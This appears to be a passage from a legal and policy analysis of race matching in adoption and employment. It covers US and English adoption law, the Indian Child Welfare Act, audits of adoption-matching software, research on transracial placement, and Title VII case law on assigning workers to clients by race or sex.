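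In November 2003 the department fined Ohio rather than the county because the state receives the federal money and must supervise those who spend it. The penalty was two per cent of one quarter's federal foster care and adoption funds, at least $1.8 million. The state blamed the county, which ran the services. The county said it had followed state rules but eventually accepted responsibility, though it maintained that its staff had not meant to break the law and that no child had suffered harm.

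Ohio appealed, but in its main brief it no longer disputed the violations or the penalty. It argued only that the department could not demand a corrective plan, because the state had repealed the offending rules in 1999. The HHS Departmental Appeals Board rejected this argument in *Decision No. 2023* (2006). It held that repealing a rule does not prove that the practice has ended, and that the department could check whether Ohio had merely replaced openly discriminatory rules with less obvious ones. The same reasoning would apply to an agency that deleted a same-race bonus from its software but kept training the software on the old placements.

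### The argument over the 1996 rule

Many child welfare professionals thought Congress had gone too far. The Child Welfare League of America told the health secretary that it was in "complete disagreement" with a reading of the law that effectively ruled out any consideration of race, and that the policy contradicted best practice (CWLA 1998). In 2008 the Evan B. Donaldson Adoption Institute, a research group, recommended that Congress again let agencies treat race as one factor.

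Their strongest point is that a white couple adopting a Black child may need to learn things a Black couple already knows, and an agency afraid of a penalty may teach them nothing. But the checklist forbids courses that only some applicants have to take, so an agency can still require every adopter, of whatever race, to take the same course on raising a child who will face racism. This costs more and teaches some families what they already know, but no one has to take the course because of their race.

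The deeper disagreement is over who should bear the burden of proof. A presumption in favour of matching requires a family of another race to show that it can meet the child's needs, whereas the present rule requires the agency to show that this child has a need that makes race relevant. Supporters of the presumption think that racism affects nearly every Black child, so requiring individual proof ignores common knowledge. Supporters of the present rule answer that caseworkers in Ohio applied the presumption equally to infants and to teenagers with strong ties to white foster parents, and that federal investigators found similar habits elsewhere. South Carolina later agreed to consider a parent's race only where a licensed professional had documented the child's need.

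The recruitment duty has fewer critics, but changes in 2026 may have weakened part of its legal support. The 1995 guidance told agencies not to exclude groups of adopters through arbitrary standards for income, age, education, family structure or housing where a less exclusionary standard would do. This addressed the complaint that agencies overlooked Black families. But it is in effect a disparate-impact test, and HHS no longer has disparate-impact rules under Title VI. The ban on matching does not depend on those rules. Delaware's *Multiethnic Placements* (2025), a policy for state caseworkers, still sets out the 1996 prohibitions in full.

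### The Manders

English law later reached a position close to the one Congress enacted in 1994. Until 2014, an agency placing a child had to give "due consideration" to the child's religion, racial origin, and cultural and linguistic background. Parliament repealed that duty for England, though not for Wales, after ministers complained that agencies were delaying adoptions in search of a perfect ethnic match. Government guidance still allowed race to be an important consideration for some children, but an agency could not delay a match solely because the available adopters were of a different race unless the circumstances were very exceptional.

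Sandeep and Reena Mander were born and brought up in Britain to Indian-born parents. After about seven years of failed fertility treatment, they approached Adopt Berkshire, a local authority agency, in spring 2016. They were willing to adopt a child of any ethnicity and to consider siblings. A social worker told Mr Mander by telephone that they should not bother to apply, because the agency placed children with parents from the "same background" and the pre-school children then waiting were white. Another social worker visited their home and recorded no doubts about them as parents, but noted that their Indian background might count against them in being matched with a child of a different ethnicity.

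The next day the agency's manager and her colleagues decided not to give the couple an application form. She explained in a letter that the agency had not had any children of Indian or Pakistani heritage in 17 months, and suggested that the couple look into adopting from India.

The agency defended the decision as a realistic prediction, saying it had to concentrate on people likely to end up with a child. At the time, a national matching service listed 1,589 approved white families but only 15 white pre-school children without significant health problems. In *Mander & Mander v RBWM & Adopt Berkshire* (2019), Judge Clarke rejected this defence. She found that the agency had room to assess the couple and had given overwhelming priority to race. The agency was also partly responsible for the poor chances it predicted, which were mainly due to agencies like it preferring to match by race.

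The most damaging evidence came from the manager. Under cross-examination she said that if the Manders had been Black African and had wanted a Black African child, the agency would have recruited them, "no doubt about it". The agency's lawyer asked the judge to find that the manager had not meant this, and the judge declined. Her answer works as a flip test by the decision-maker herself. Her hypothetical couple also differed from the Manders in wanting a Black child specifically, but the Manders had already said that they would take a child of any ethnicity, so changing the couple's race was enough to change the result. Her answer also shows the effect of the counterpart pool. The agency knew of Black children who needed homes and of no Asian ones, so a rule with no hostility to Indian families excluded them completely.

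The manager may well have wanted only to find good matches for waiting children, but the judge held that this was a motive, and that motive is irrelevant to whether discrimination has occurred. She relied on cases about grammar school places, admission to a swimming pool and entry to a Jewish school. Those cases distinguish the fact on which a decision was based from the reason that fact mattered to the person deciding. A decision based on race is direct discrimination even if the person making it had kind reasons.

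The agency also relied on its duty to put the child's welfare first. The judge held that this duty applies when an agency is deciding about a particular child, whereas the Manders' case concerned the recruitment of adopters. At the recruitment stage there is no child whose needs could make race relevant, and English regulations did not let an agency collect applicants' race until later in the process. Adopt Berkshire had added an unofficial screening meeting before the application form and applied its racial criterion there, when it could not be justified.

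Each of the Manders won at least £18,000 for distress, before adjustment for inflation, and together they recovered £60,013 for the cost of adopting a boy from the United States. The judge refused aggravated damages because she had not found that the discrimination was intentional, and she dismissed a separate human rights claim. A county court judgment does not bind other courts, and this one did not decide what happens if an agency approves a couple and then passes them over for a particular child because of race. British law has no general defence of justification for direct race discrimination, so the agency would probably have to rely on its duty to that child, and on evidence about the child rather than about Asian or Black children in general.

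### Tribal children

The Indian Child Welfare Act of 1978 requires a state court placing a Native child for adoption to prefer the child's extended family, then other members of the child's tribe, then other Native families, unless there is good cause to do otherwise. Congress passed the act after surveys showed that between a quarter and a third of Native American children were living apart from their families, in foster homes, adoptive homes or institutions. The 1996 adoption law did not change the act.

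Defenders of the Indian Child Welfare Act argue that it does not match children by race. The Act covers a child who belongs to a federally recognised tribe, or who is eligible to join one and has a parent who belongs. Native ancestry alone is not enough. *Supreme Court Denies Latest Challenge to Indian Child Welfare Act* (Spears, 2026) reports that, according to Indigenous legal scholars, the law rests on the relationship between tribal governments and the United States. The Supreme Court accepted this kind of argument in *Morton v. Mancari* (1974), when it upheld a hiring preference for tribal members at the Bureau of Indian Affairs. It treated the preference as political and asked only whether it was rationally connected to Congress's obligations to the tribes, a far easier test to meet than strict scrutiny.

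The Indian Child Welfare Act legally recognizes a tribe's own interest in its children, an interest that Black social workers could not get the courts to recognize for Black communities. The comparison has force, but the United States has treaties with tribal governments and has no such relationship with Black Americans.

The argument that these preferences are political rather than racial is weakest on descent. Opponents stress that a child usually qualifies through a parent's blood, and Goldwater Institute's *Goldwater Asks Supreme Court for Justice for Native American Kids* (2026) described the effect as treating children differently "based on the color of their skin". However, citizenship commonly passes by descent, and inheriting the right to a British passport is not usually considered a racial classification. The objection is stronger against the third preference, which covers families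 from other tribes. Such a family has no political tie to the child's tribe, so what it shares with the child looks more like race. In 2021 a federal appeals court divided equally on that preference, which left standing a lower court's ruling against it.

In *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that Congress had the power to pass the Indian Child Welfare Act, but it did not decide whether the Act's placement preferences were racial discrimination. It held that the people seeking to adopt lacked standing, meaning the right to bring that claim. They had sued federal officials, but state courts and agencies apply the preferences, so an order against the federal officials would not have helped them. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that the discrimination question remained serious.

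A second challenge to the Indian Child Welfare Act failed in 2026. Nathan and Kellie Reyelts, white foster parents in Minnesota, wanted to adopt twins in their care who were enrolled in the Red Lake Nation, but the courts supported placing the twins with their maternal grandmother. According to The Imprint's *Minnesota court rejects ICWA challenge*, the state supreme court held that the couple had no standing to raise an equal protection claim. In its *Brief in Opposition* (2026) to the U.S. Supreme Court, the county argued that the case was simpler, because the juvenile court had relied on ordinary best-interests grounds when it refused to let the couple join the proceedings. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 5 October 2026, as Pieklo (2026) reported in *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge to Indian Child Welfare Act* for the Native American Rights Fund, which defends the Act. That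 refusal did not decide the merits. The case was also an awkward test of the Act, since federal law already encourages states to consider relatives first for children of every race.

### Minnesota's family preservation law

Minnesota has tried to help Black families, for whom it cannot rely on tribal sovereignty. Its African American Family Preservation and Child Welfare Disproportionality Act of 2024 requires counties to work harder to keep families together and to reunite those they have separated. Minnesota DCYF's *Minnesota African American Family Preservation Child Welfare Disproportionality Act* gives the state's reasons, including that in 2025 Black children were 16 per cent of the state's children but 29 per cent of its child protection cases. The law also covers other groups with high rates of child protection involvement, including children from low-income families and disabled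 children.

The state began with a trial in Hennepin and Ramsey counties. In December 2025, Hennepin County judge Matthew Frank struck down the phased start. Sahan Journal's *Rollout of landmark Minnesota child welfare reform ruled unconstitutional* quotes his objection that it discriminated by race and by the "randomness of geography and timing". Lawmakers have since provided $15 million to help counties prepare, and the law takes effect statewide on 1 January 2027. Applying it statewide addresses the objection about geography but not the one about race, so a further challenge is likely.

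How Minnesota's law would fare in court depends on how counties apply it. Extra help to keep a child at home or place the child with a relative comes before any search for an unrelated family, so it does not match child and adopter by race. It still classifies the child by race, and a court would apply strict scrutiny if race decided who got the help. In Washington State, HHS raised concerns that race alone determined which children the state referred to a Seattle office for African American children, and the state reorganised the office and renamed it after Martin Luther King. Minnesota's new African American Child and Family Well-Being Unit instead advises counties and monitors data, and does not take cases by race. The law also covers poor and disabled children of every race, which helps the state's case, but a child who is neither poor nor disabled would be covered if Black and not if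 white.

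## Adoption matching software and what same-race placement achieves

Under the 1996 law, an American agency may consider what race of child a family says it wants. HHS Office for Civil Rights (2005) investigated how adoption staff in South Carolina used software to enforce that preference. It interviewed about 78 adoption staff, read some 150 files on prospective parents and ran its own searches in the state's database. Its October 2005 letter found the state in breach of the law, and is the closest thing to an official ruling on an automated racial match.

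### How the South Carolina search worked

Everyone who wanted to adopt marked which of 78 traits, such as asthma, depression and bedwetting, they could accept in a child. The checklist included race, with entries for Black, White, Black/White and Other. Staff entered the answers in a statewide database.

A caseworker looking for a family often began by asking a colleague who knew the families in the region. The caseworker usually mentioned only the child's race, age, sex and most serious problems, and the colleague suggested only families who had said they would take a child of that race. The caseworker also described the child on a request form, which had room for 39 of the 78 traits. The program then removed every family that had not accepted all the traits marked on the form. The caseworker read the files of the remaining families and took the best three to five to a committee, which chose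 among them.

If too few families were left, many caseworkers changed the description and searched again. For a five-year-old, they might search among families who wanted a child aged six to nine. Others changed the child's sex, or played down or left out a medical problem. They explained that parents often change their minds once they hear about a particular child. But nearly all of them said they would not change the child's race or tick more than one race to get a longer list. When the altered searches failed, most either advertised for a family or waited and searched again later, hoping that new families had joined.

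The investigators ran a flip test on the child, in which they invented six children and searched for families for each one several times, changing only the child's race. The table shows how many families the program returned.

| Invented child | Race left blank | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girl aged 1 to 5 with a learning disability and mild emotional problems | 48 | 34 | 19 |
| Girl aged 13 or over with a learning disability and a mental illness | 4 | 4 | 0 |
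| All six children together | 439 | 324 | 163 |

Entering the child's race removed 26 per cent of the families for a white child and 63 per cent for a Black child. It left no families for the Black teenager, so her caseworker would have had to wait, although four families in the database had accepted everything else about her.

### Why the search was unlawful

The state argued that parents made the racial choice and the computer only recorded it. The investigators replied that the state had decided which of the parents' wishes to enforce. Its staff never searched on half of the checklist and relaxed most of the other answers when they needed a longer list, but they held families to their answer on race. The state was therefore classifying children by race itself, and had to pass strict scrutiny.

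South Carolina also said the filter saved time, since a couple who wanted a white child would never agree to adopt a Black child. The investigators answered that convenience cannot justify a racial classification. Staff could call all the families best able to care for the child, whatever race they had asked for, and let them say no. This is close to the tacit accommodation that Banks thought the Constitution allowed.

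The state's best argument was that a child needs parents who want her, and people who asked for a child of another race might not love her. The investigators agreed that finding loving parents is a compelling aim. But a box someone ticked before hearing about any child is poor evidence of how they would feel about a particular child, and the staff said the same about preferences for every other trait.

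The letter objects that staff treated race more rigidly than other traits and that they removed families because of race without looking at the individual child. It leaves open whether the second objection is enough by itself to make a practice unlawful. An agency that enforced all 78 answers equally rigidly would avoid the first objection but not the second. If the second is enough, almost any automatic filter on adopters' racial preferences is unlawful, which is hard to reconcile with federal guidance that lets agencies take those preferences into account.

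Race also affected decisions after the program had run. For Melana, a Black infant, it returned 37 families in April 2002. The caseworker crossed some off and noted her reasons. She wrote only "White" next to one couple. The program had already removed families who would not accept a Black child, so this couple had presumably said they would. All four families who went to the committee were Black. In another case, a committee chose one family for Black twins partly because it was a "better color match" than a couple whose file described them as light brown and dark brown. Staff questioned a Black child who asked for white parents, but usually went along with children who wanted parents of their own race. These cases are evidence against the claim that staff were only carrying out other people's wishes.

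The Administration for Children and Families (2006), the part of the health department that funds state foster care, adopted the findings. It withheld two per cent of the state's federal money for one quarter, about $107,481, and said it would do the same in each later quarter of that financial year until the state complied.

In the South Carolina Department of Social Services' *Corrective Action and Resolution Plan* (2007), the state denied that it had discriminated but agreed to let staff consider race only if a licensed professional from outside the agency explained in writing why this was the only way to serve a particular child's interests. It also agreed to stop asking birth parents what race of adopter they wanted and to remove information about race from family assessments. A monitor had to receive the papers whenever a committee chose a same-race family over a family of another race,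 but not when it did the reverse, which gave staff a small reason to avoid same-race families even when they were the better choice. The plan doesn't mention the computer search, but its general ban on using race covers it. The required yearly report on how long children of each race waited, broken down by office and caseworker, was probably the most useful requirement for detecting hidden race matching.

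### What race does to a Pennsylvania score

Pennsylvania's tool also works from a checklist, but it deducts points, whereas South Carolina's program removed families. For behaviour and health, a family can mark a trait as acceptable, unacceptable or "will consider", which earns half the points. For race, the form offers only "preferred" and "not preferred". A couple who hoped for a white child but would gladly consider a Black one therefore gets zero points on race for a Black child, the same as a couple who would refuse.

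The original design also listed six racial and ethnic groups as separate items worth 100 points each. In the earlier example, race accounted for 100 of a white girl's 425 possible points, or 24 per cent. If she were both Black and Hispanic, race would account for 200 of 525 points, or 38 per cent. By comparison, a child's emotional disability or history of abuse was worth ten points.

The redesigned spreadsheet lets staff change any weight, so a caseworker with a short list of families for a Black teenager can set the weight on race to zero and search again. South Carolina's caseworkers in effect refused to do this, and the tool cannot make anyone do it. In a survey by Slaugh and colleagues, 65 per cent of Pennsylvania caseworkers said they knew of colleagues whose personal preferences led them to view some families negatively.

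The researchers also studied outcomes for 1,514 children whom the service helped between 2005 and 2013. The service's managers gave each outcome a value, from 1 for adoption to 0 for leaving care at eighteen without a family, with 0.7 for living with a relative. About 41 per cent of the children were adopted, and the average value was 0.64. Among children with similar ages and recorded needs, the expected value was 0.034 lower for Black children and 0.051 lower for Hispanic children. The gap for Black children is about as large as the effect of one more year of age for an eight-year-old.

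This evidence is modest. In a second model, which predicted only whether the outcome was good, the gap for Black children was no longer statistically significant and the gap for Hispanic children was only weakly significant. The method the researchers used to choose which factors to include also tends to make the effects of the chosen factors look more certain than they are. The analysis cannot show whether adopters, caseworkers or weak recruitment caused the gaps, and it covers only children whom counties had already struggled to place.

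To estimate what a better tool could achieve, the researchers simulated the whole exchange. Searching across regions twice as large, with full information about what families wanted, produced about 21 more adoptions a year among the 239 children who joined annually. The simulated children had only an age, a number of special needs and a home region, so the simulation supports wider searches and better information in general, but it cannot show whether giving race 100 points helps Black children or lengthens their wait.

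### Family-Match and newer tools

Family-Match is the best-known commercial tool of this kind. Thea Ramirez, a former social worker, developed it through her nonprofit Adoption-Share with Gian Gonzaga, who had managed the algorithms behind the dating site eharmony. The tool's *Family Match Info Sheet* (2022) credited it with 700 matches, 400 placements and 310 adoptions in Florida, its first state. If these figures are right, 57 per cent of matches became placements. They don't show how many of the children would have found a family without it.

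Ho and Burke's *Does an AI tool help boost adoptions?* (Associated Press, 2023) reported much worse results elsewhere. Trials in Virginia and Georgia produced only one or two adoptions a year, and both states dropped the tool. Georgia had 1,410 adoptions from foster care in 2020, according to the Georgia Department of Human Services' *Adoption-matching Pilot Launches in Georgia* (2021). Social workers in three states said that Family-Match often led them to families who didn't want the child, while Florida agencies said it helped them reach more prospective parents. According to a longer version of the investigation carried by FBC News, Ramirez had overstated the tool's capabilities to officials, and Virginia and Georgia later resumed business with her, Georgia at no charge.

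The algorithm is proprietary, so an outsider cannot change a child's race and rerun the search as the investigators did in South Carolina. An agency can run this test, and it has good reason to do so before signing a contract, because the 1996 law applies to the agency regardless of who wrote the software.

Agencies have continued to buy and build such tools. In Florida, St. Johns County's *Family-Match Software Licensing Agreement* (2025) added a customer for the tool in January 2025, and the Florida Senate's *Family-Match* (2025) requested more state money for it the next month. That November, President Trump signed an executive order, *Fostering the Future for American Children and Families* (Federal Register, 2025), that tells the health department to help states use artificial intelligence to match children with carers. The order also requires a yearly scorecard on matching, broken placements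 and time in care, but does not define a good match. The Administration for Children and Families' *Technology Enhanced Adoptive Family Recruiting and Matching* programme, announced in 2026, will pay four regional centres to design and test such systems.

Indiana is further along. The Indiana Department of Child Services' *DCS to receive grant from ACF* (2026) announced about $600,000 for "predictive risk models" and didn't mention matching, but Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026) reported on 1 December that the three-year project, which began in September, will build an algorithm to pair foster children with families. The algorithm will look for patterns in successful past placements and try to repeat them, and staff will be able to override it. The need is urgent, since 228 children spent more than 23 hours in the agency's offices in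 2025 because they had no home to go to.

A program that learns from past successes can't learn how the placements staff ruled out would have gone. South Carolina's files, for example, contain no outcome for Melana with the couple her caseworker crossed off. A program trained on such files would have many successful same-race placements to learn from and few others, because staff rarely allowed others. Even if Indiana left race out of the data, staff overrides could bring it back into the matching, just as a caseworker, not the computer, wrote "White" on the list. Indiana could check for this by recording each override along with the race of the child and of both families.

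### What studies of same-race placement can show

The developers of such a program would need to know whether children do better with families of their own race. Researchers have had to study this with weaker designs than those of the Oakland and Tennessee experiments on doctors and teachers.

In 2022 the social work researcher Catherine LaBrenz and her colleagues used national foster care data to examine whether children matched with foster parents of their own race had more stable placements. Such administrative data cover many children, but it is hard to separate the effect of race from the reasons for a placement. Suppose 60 of 100 same-race placements are with relatives, compared with 5 of 100 placements with families of another race. If 80 per cent of placements with relatives last a year and 60 per cent of all others do, regardless of race, then 72 per cent of the same-race placements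 will last, compared with 61 per cent of the rest. The 11-point gap is due entirely to the larger share of placements with relatives. Researchers can remove this difference by comparing only unrelated carers, but they can't adjust for everything a caseworker knew about the child.

A more convincing study might use emergency placements. When a child comes into care at night, the choice of home may depend on which one has a free bed. If bed availability is close to random, researchers can compare children who arrive when a same-race home has space with children who arrive when none does. But the result would apply to short-term foster care and might not hold for adoption.

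South Carolina's staff claimed that research favoured same-race families. The HHS Office for Civil Rights replied that it knew of no study that conclusively showed this. It cited a 1997 review by Rita Simon and Howard Altstein, which found that the data showed "unequivocally" that transracial adoption serves children's interests. It also cited a 1988 book by Richard Barth and Marian Berry, which reported that transracial placements were no more likely than others to break down. That finding undercuts the staff's argument that matching by race prevents failed placements.

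Later work on self-esteem also supports this conclusion. In 2007 Femmie Juffer and Marinus van IJzendoorn combined 18 studies of 2,198 adoptees and found no difference in self-esteem between same-race and transracial adoptees. But "unequivocally" is too strong. The white families in these studies had volunteered, and many had passed extra screening that other adopters did not face, so they may have been unusually well prepared. A Black teenager can also have high self-esteem and still not know how to deal with a hostile shop assistant or police officer, the skill defenders of matching care about most.

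Ruth McRoy and Louis Zurcher looked at racial identity more directly in 1983, when they compared 30 Black adolescents with white adoptive parents and 30 with Black adoptive parents. The two groups had similar self-esteem. The racial identity of those with white parents depended a good deal on whether they lived and went to school among other Black people. With 60 families, the study could detect only large differences, but it suggests that a family's surroundings may matter as much as its race. An agency that wants to consider surroundings would have to ask every family about them, because the investigators found it unlawful for South Carolina to ask about neighbours, schools and churches only when people wanted to adopt across racial lines.

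National trends are weaker evidence about children's welfare. A federal review published in 2020 found that transracial adoptions had risen from about a fifth of adoptions from foster care in the mid-2000s to more than a quarter by 2017–19. Caseworkers' practice had clearly changed, and the fines in Ohio and South Carolina may have contributed. But the comparison starts a decade after the 1994 Act and includes no states exempt from it, so it can't isolate the law's effect. A larger share of transracial adoptions also doesn't prove that Black children wait less time for adoption, which was the law's purpose.

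### How much of the wait comes from adopters

Black children wait partly because of adopters' preferences, not only because of caseworkers. The economist Mariagiovanna Baccara and her colleagues studied a service through which adopters apply for particular babies, many not yet born. Their 2014 article found strong preferences for girls and against Black children. In an earlier version, they estimated that a baby who was not Black was at least seven times as likely as a Black baby to attract a given adopter's interest. Real applications that carry costs are better evidence of what people want than answers on a form. But these applications were for private infant adoptions, and people who apply to foster care agencies may be more open to adopting Black children.

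South Carolina's searches are consistent with that picture, though the gap is smaller. Of the 439 families that the six searches returned with race left blank, 276 had not said they would take a Black child. If staff had called all 276 and one in ten had agreed to be considered, the Black children would have had about 28 more families, 17 per cent more than the 163 they had. Some of the 28 might have been poor parents for a Black child, but a few such calls could lead to a home for a child with no families on her list.

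### Weighing a match against a wait

Suppose a suitable family of another race is ready now, and a caseworker wonders whether to spend a year looking for a same-race family. Let b be the benefit of a match, d the harm from a year's delay, and q the chance that the search succeeds. If the first family is still available after a year, waiting helps the child only when:

q × b > d

The Pennsylvania figures give a rough estimate of d. On the managers' scale, the expected outcome falls by 0.034 per year of age at eight and by about 0.067 at thirteen. If an eight-year-old has an even chance of finding a same-race family, the match must be worth at least 0.068 to justify the wait. If a thirteen-year-old has a one-in-four chance, it must be worth 0.27, almost as much as the difference between being adopted and living with a relative. None of the research on transracial adoptees suggests a benefit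 of that size. If the first family might adopt someone else in the meantime, the match must be worth even more.

These numbers probably understate the harm of delay. They compare children who joined the exchange at different ages rather than follow the same children as they waited. The scale records only where a child ended up, so a child adopted after three years in care scores the same as one adopted after three months. For infants, the data show almost no loss from being a year older, but a baby who waits still spends that year without permanent parents.

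A defender of matching can fairly reply that b differs between children. A fifteen-year-old who has always lived in a Black neighbourhood and says she would run away from a white home may gain a great deal from a match, and the 1996 law leaves room for a case like hers. The result is different for an infant about whom the agency knows little except race.

When two suitable families are ready on the same day, the delay d is zero, and even a small benefit from matching by race would favour the same-race family. Federal law still forbids using race to choose between them, so avoiding delay cannot be the only justification for the ban. Recruiting more Black families would make this situation more common. An agency that approves them before a child needs one can consider both same-race and other families without making the child wait, then choose based on what each family can do for the child.

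## Hiring and assigning workers to match clients

When a home-care company, call centre or shop matches its staff to clients by race or sex, the person who loses out is usually its own worker, unlike the families an adoption agency turns down. The main law is therefore Title VII.

Title VII forbids employers to refuse to hire people, dismiss them or give them worse pay or conditions because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It also forbids them to "limit, segregate, or classify" staff on those grounds in any way that tends to deprive someone of job opportunities or otherwise harms their status as an employee. A rule that assigns Black workers to Black clients could violate either ban.

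The statute makes an exception where a trait is a "bona fide occupational qualification", meaning that the particular business reasonably needs it to operate normally. In 1964 the senators who steered the bill gave three examples: a French cook for a French restaurant, men for a professional baseball team, and a salesman of a particular religion for a business that wants customers of that religion. Only the last matches workers to customers. The exception covers religion, sex and national origin, but not race. *Race as Mission Critical* (Leach 2004) says that Congress flatly rejected the idea that race could ever qualify.

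Courts read the permitted exceptions narrowly because, as Perkins (2025) explains, a broad exception would make the ban ineffective. Customers' preferences rarely justify an exception. In 1971 a federal appeals court rejected Pan Am's argument that it could hire only women as cabin crew because passengers preferred them. Ten years later another court said that a company could not deny a woman a job because Latin American clients might refuse to deal with her.

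### Intimate care

Brenda Chaney, a Black certified nursing assistant (CNA), worked at an Indiana nursing home in 2006. Her assignment sheet included the note "Prefers No Black CNAs" for one resident. Chaney once found the resident on the floor, too weak to stand, and had to search the building for a white colleague instead of helping her up. The home fired Chaney after three months, and she sued.

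In *Chaney v. Plainfield Healthcare Center* (2010), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, held that a company's wish to satisfy customers' racial preferences is no defence under Title VII. It sent the case back for trial on whether the nursing home had created a hostile workplace and fired Chaney because of her race.

The home had relied on earlier cases that let hospitals assign staff by sex to protect patients' privacy. The court held that undressing in front of a carer of the opposite sex intrudes on privacy in a way that a carer's race does not. The law likewise allows changing rooms to be separated by sex but not by race. A resident might feel just as uncomfortable with a Black carer as with a male one, so the strength of the discomfort cannot explain why the law treats the two cases differently. The court was deciding which discomforts an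 employer may act on, as philosophers do when they try to separate acceptable reaction qualifications from prejudice.

The home also cited Indiana's rules on residents' right to choose who cares for them. The court read these rules as requiring the home, at most, to admit an aide whom a resident hires at her own expense. Title VII would not normally apply to that resident, because it covers only employers with at least fifteen employees. But Section 1981, a separate federal law against racial discrimination in contracts, applies to employers of any size.

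Finally, the home argued that its policy protected Black staff from abuse. The judges suggested instead warning residents before admission, trying to change their behaviour, and letting staff ask for protection from residents who harassed them. In scheduling software, the last option would be a button that lets any worker decline an abusive client, replacing the field for the client's racial preference. The company would also have to make up lost hours, or the workers whom clients abuse most would lose income by using the button.

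Employers can sometimes justify matching by sex for reasons other than bodily privacy. In *Healey v. Southwood Psychiatric Hospital* (1996), a children's hospital had moved a woman to the night shift because it wanted both men and women on every shift. Some of its patients had been sexually abused, and the hospital argued that they needed staff of both sexes to confide in. The Third Circuit accepted this as an exception to the ban on sex discrimination. Employers still have to show that the match relates to the work, so a home-care company has a much better case for matching by sex when a carer washes a client than when the carer delivers lunch.

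Britain permits some racial matching that Title VII does not. The Equality Act 2010 lets an employer require a particular race if the job calls for it and the requirement is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. An older British law had a narrower exception for personal services that promote the welfare of a racial group. A London nursery relied on it around 1990 to seek an Afro-Caribbean worker who could talk and read to children in dialect, and an appeal tribunal ruled in its favor. Lambeth council wanted Black or Asian managers for its housing benefit service, but the Court of Appeal refused it the same exception because the managers would have little direct contact with tenants.

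### Callers and recruiters

In the autumn of 1994, Shirley Ferrill worked for the Parker Group, calling voters for a candidate for governor of Alabama. About 60 per cent of the company's business was calls urging people to vote. It matched callers to voters by race in roughly a tenth of those calls, apparently only when a client asked. Black callers used one script to call Black voters, and white callers used another to call white voters. The company put the two groups in separate rooms because this made supervision easier.

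In *Ferrill v. The Parker Group* (1999), the Eleventh Circuit held the company liable for knowingly assigning work by race, even though it accepted that the company bore no ill will towards Black people. Ferrill sued under Section 1981 because she worked through a temping agency and so could not sue the company under Title VII. The court declined to create an exception for race, although older decisions had speculated about one for undercover police officers and actors. It upheld $500 for Ferrill's humiliation but struck out $4,000 in punitive damages, which require malice or reckless disregard of someone's rights.

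The court did not consider the company's best argument, that choosing who delivers a political message is itself political speech, because the company raised it too late. The company also claimed to match callers with Midwestern accents to Midwestern voters. Accent would be a less direct basis for pairing than race, though it can be a proxy for race or national origin.

The judges relied on the Second Circuit's *Knight v. Nassau County Civil Service Commission* (1981) to describe the stereotype behind race-matched calling. James Knight, a Black personnel specialist, wrote civil service examinations for a county in New York. In 1973 the county moved him, against his wishes, to recruiting minority applicants, apparently because it expected him to relate to them better than a white colleague would. His pay stayed the same. The court held that the county violated both Title VII and the Constitution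 by assigning him the work on the assumption that his race made him better at it.

The county also moved Knight because it had little examination work left, and because he knew the tests and lived near the area where it was recruiting. The judges thought some of these reasons might justify moving him to the recruitment division, but not assigning him specifically to minority recruitment. An employer with a sound practical reason for an assignment can therefore still lose if race decided which part of the work someone received.

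### Separate shops on equal pay

Knight won although he had lost no pay, but Kevin Stuckey later made a similar complaint and did not win. Stuckey, a Black sales manager, worked at an AutoZone car-parts shop in a largely Hispanic part of Chicago. In July 2012 the district manager, who was also Black, transferred him to another shop with the same pay and duties. According to Stuckey, the manager said he wanted to keep the first shop "predominantly Hispanic". The manager denied this and said Stuckey had wanted to leave.

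The EEOC sued on Stuckey's behalf and pointed out in its brief that at least 26 of the shop's 32 employees were Hispanic, and that the store manager had described customers who preferred Hispanic staff. Language did not fully explain this preference, because Hispanic customers spoke English and some Hispanic employees spoke no Spanish. But several Black employees had asked to leave the shop because they could not communicate well with customers.

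In *EEOC v. AutoZone* (2017), the Seventh Circuit assumed for argument's sake that the company had segregated an employee, Stuckey, by race, and still ruled in the company's favour. The EEOC argued that racial segregation automatically violates Title VII's second ban. The court replied that this reading would make the ban's words about lost opportunities meaningless, and that Stuckey, who had admitted he "didn't mind" leaving, had shown no such loss.

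Three judges dissented when the Seventh Circuit refused to rehear the case as a full court. They compared the court's reasoning to "separate but equal" and argued that a job at a particular shop is itself an opportunity, so a company that keeps one shop Hispanic and another Black denies each worker any job at a location where "his race is not a match".

The majority relied on a rule that sideways transfers do not normally count as harm. The Supreme Court's *Muldrow* decision, which requires only some harm, has since weakened that position. Stuckey might still lose on his own evidence, but many workers whom a program sends to shops where customers resemble them would have a stronger case.

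### A boot camp and a police precinct

People who work for a public body can also sue under the Constitution, where the employer can argue that a racial match passes strict scrutiny. Illinois won that argument in the Seventh Circuit's *Wittmer v. Peters* (1996). In 1993 the state had opened a prison boot camp for young offenders, where officers treated inmates as drill sergeants treat recruits. About 68 per cent of the inmates were Black. Officials appointed a Black man as lieutenant although he had ranked forty-second on the test for the post, and three white officers who had ranked third, sixth and eighth sued.

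The state's experts on prison administration said that Black inmates were unlikely to accept such harsh discipline without some Black people in authority. The court calculated that without the appointment, fewer than 6 per cent of the security staff would have been Black, and no supervisor would have been a Black man. The white officers' experts replied only that guards don't need to share the inmates' race to be effective, which nobody disputed.

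Judge Richard Posner, who wrote the opinion, did not think the state could make its staff mirror the inmates or give in to prisoners who demanded guards of their own race. He left open whether race could matter in staffing an ordinary prison. He also wrote that officials could not keep relying on research from ordinary prisons once better studies of boot camps were possible. Two years later the same court refused to extend the ruling to Chicago's firefighters.

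New York City lost a case that looked similar. In August 1997, white police officers in Brooklyn's 70th Precinct beat and tortured Abner Louima, a Black Haitian immigrant. The city moved 26 Black and Black Hispanic officers into the precinct and admitted that it had chosen them by race. Twenty-four officers sued, a jury awarded each of them $50,000, and the Second Circuit upheld the awards in *Patrolmen's Benevolent Association v. City of New York* (2002).

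New York also had an expert, a former police director who testified that the transfers had calmed the area. Its opponents responded with evidence about this precinct. Officers who had visited the neighbourhood described no riots or looting. The city said it faced an emergency, but it made the transfers permanent and used ordinary procedures that took several weeks. Residents insulted the new officers, and colleagues suspected them of spying for internal affairs. A sociologist who had been a police officer suggested asking for volunteers, or sending Creole-speaking Haitian American officers and others with training in community relations.

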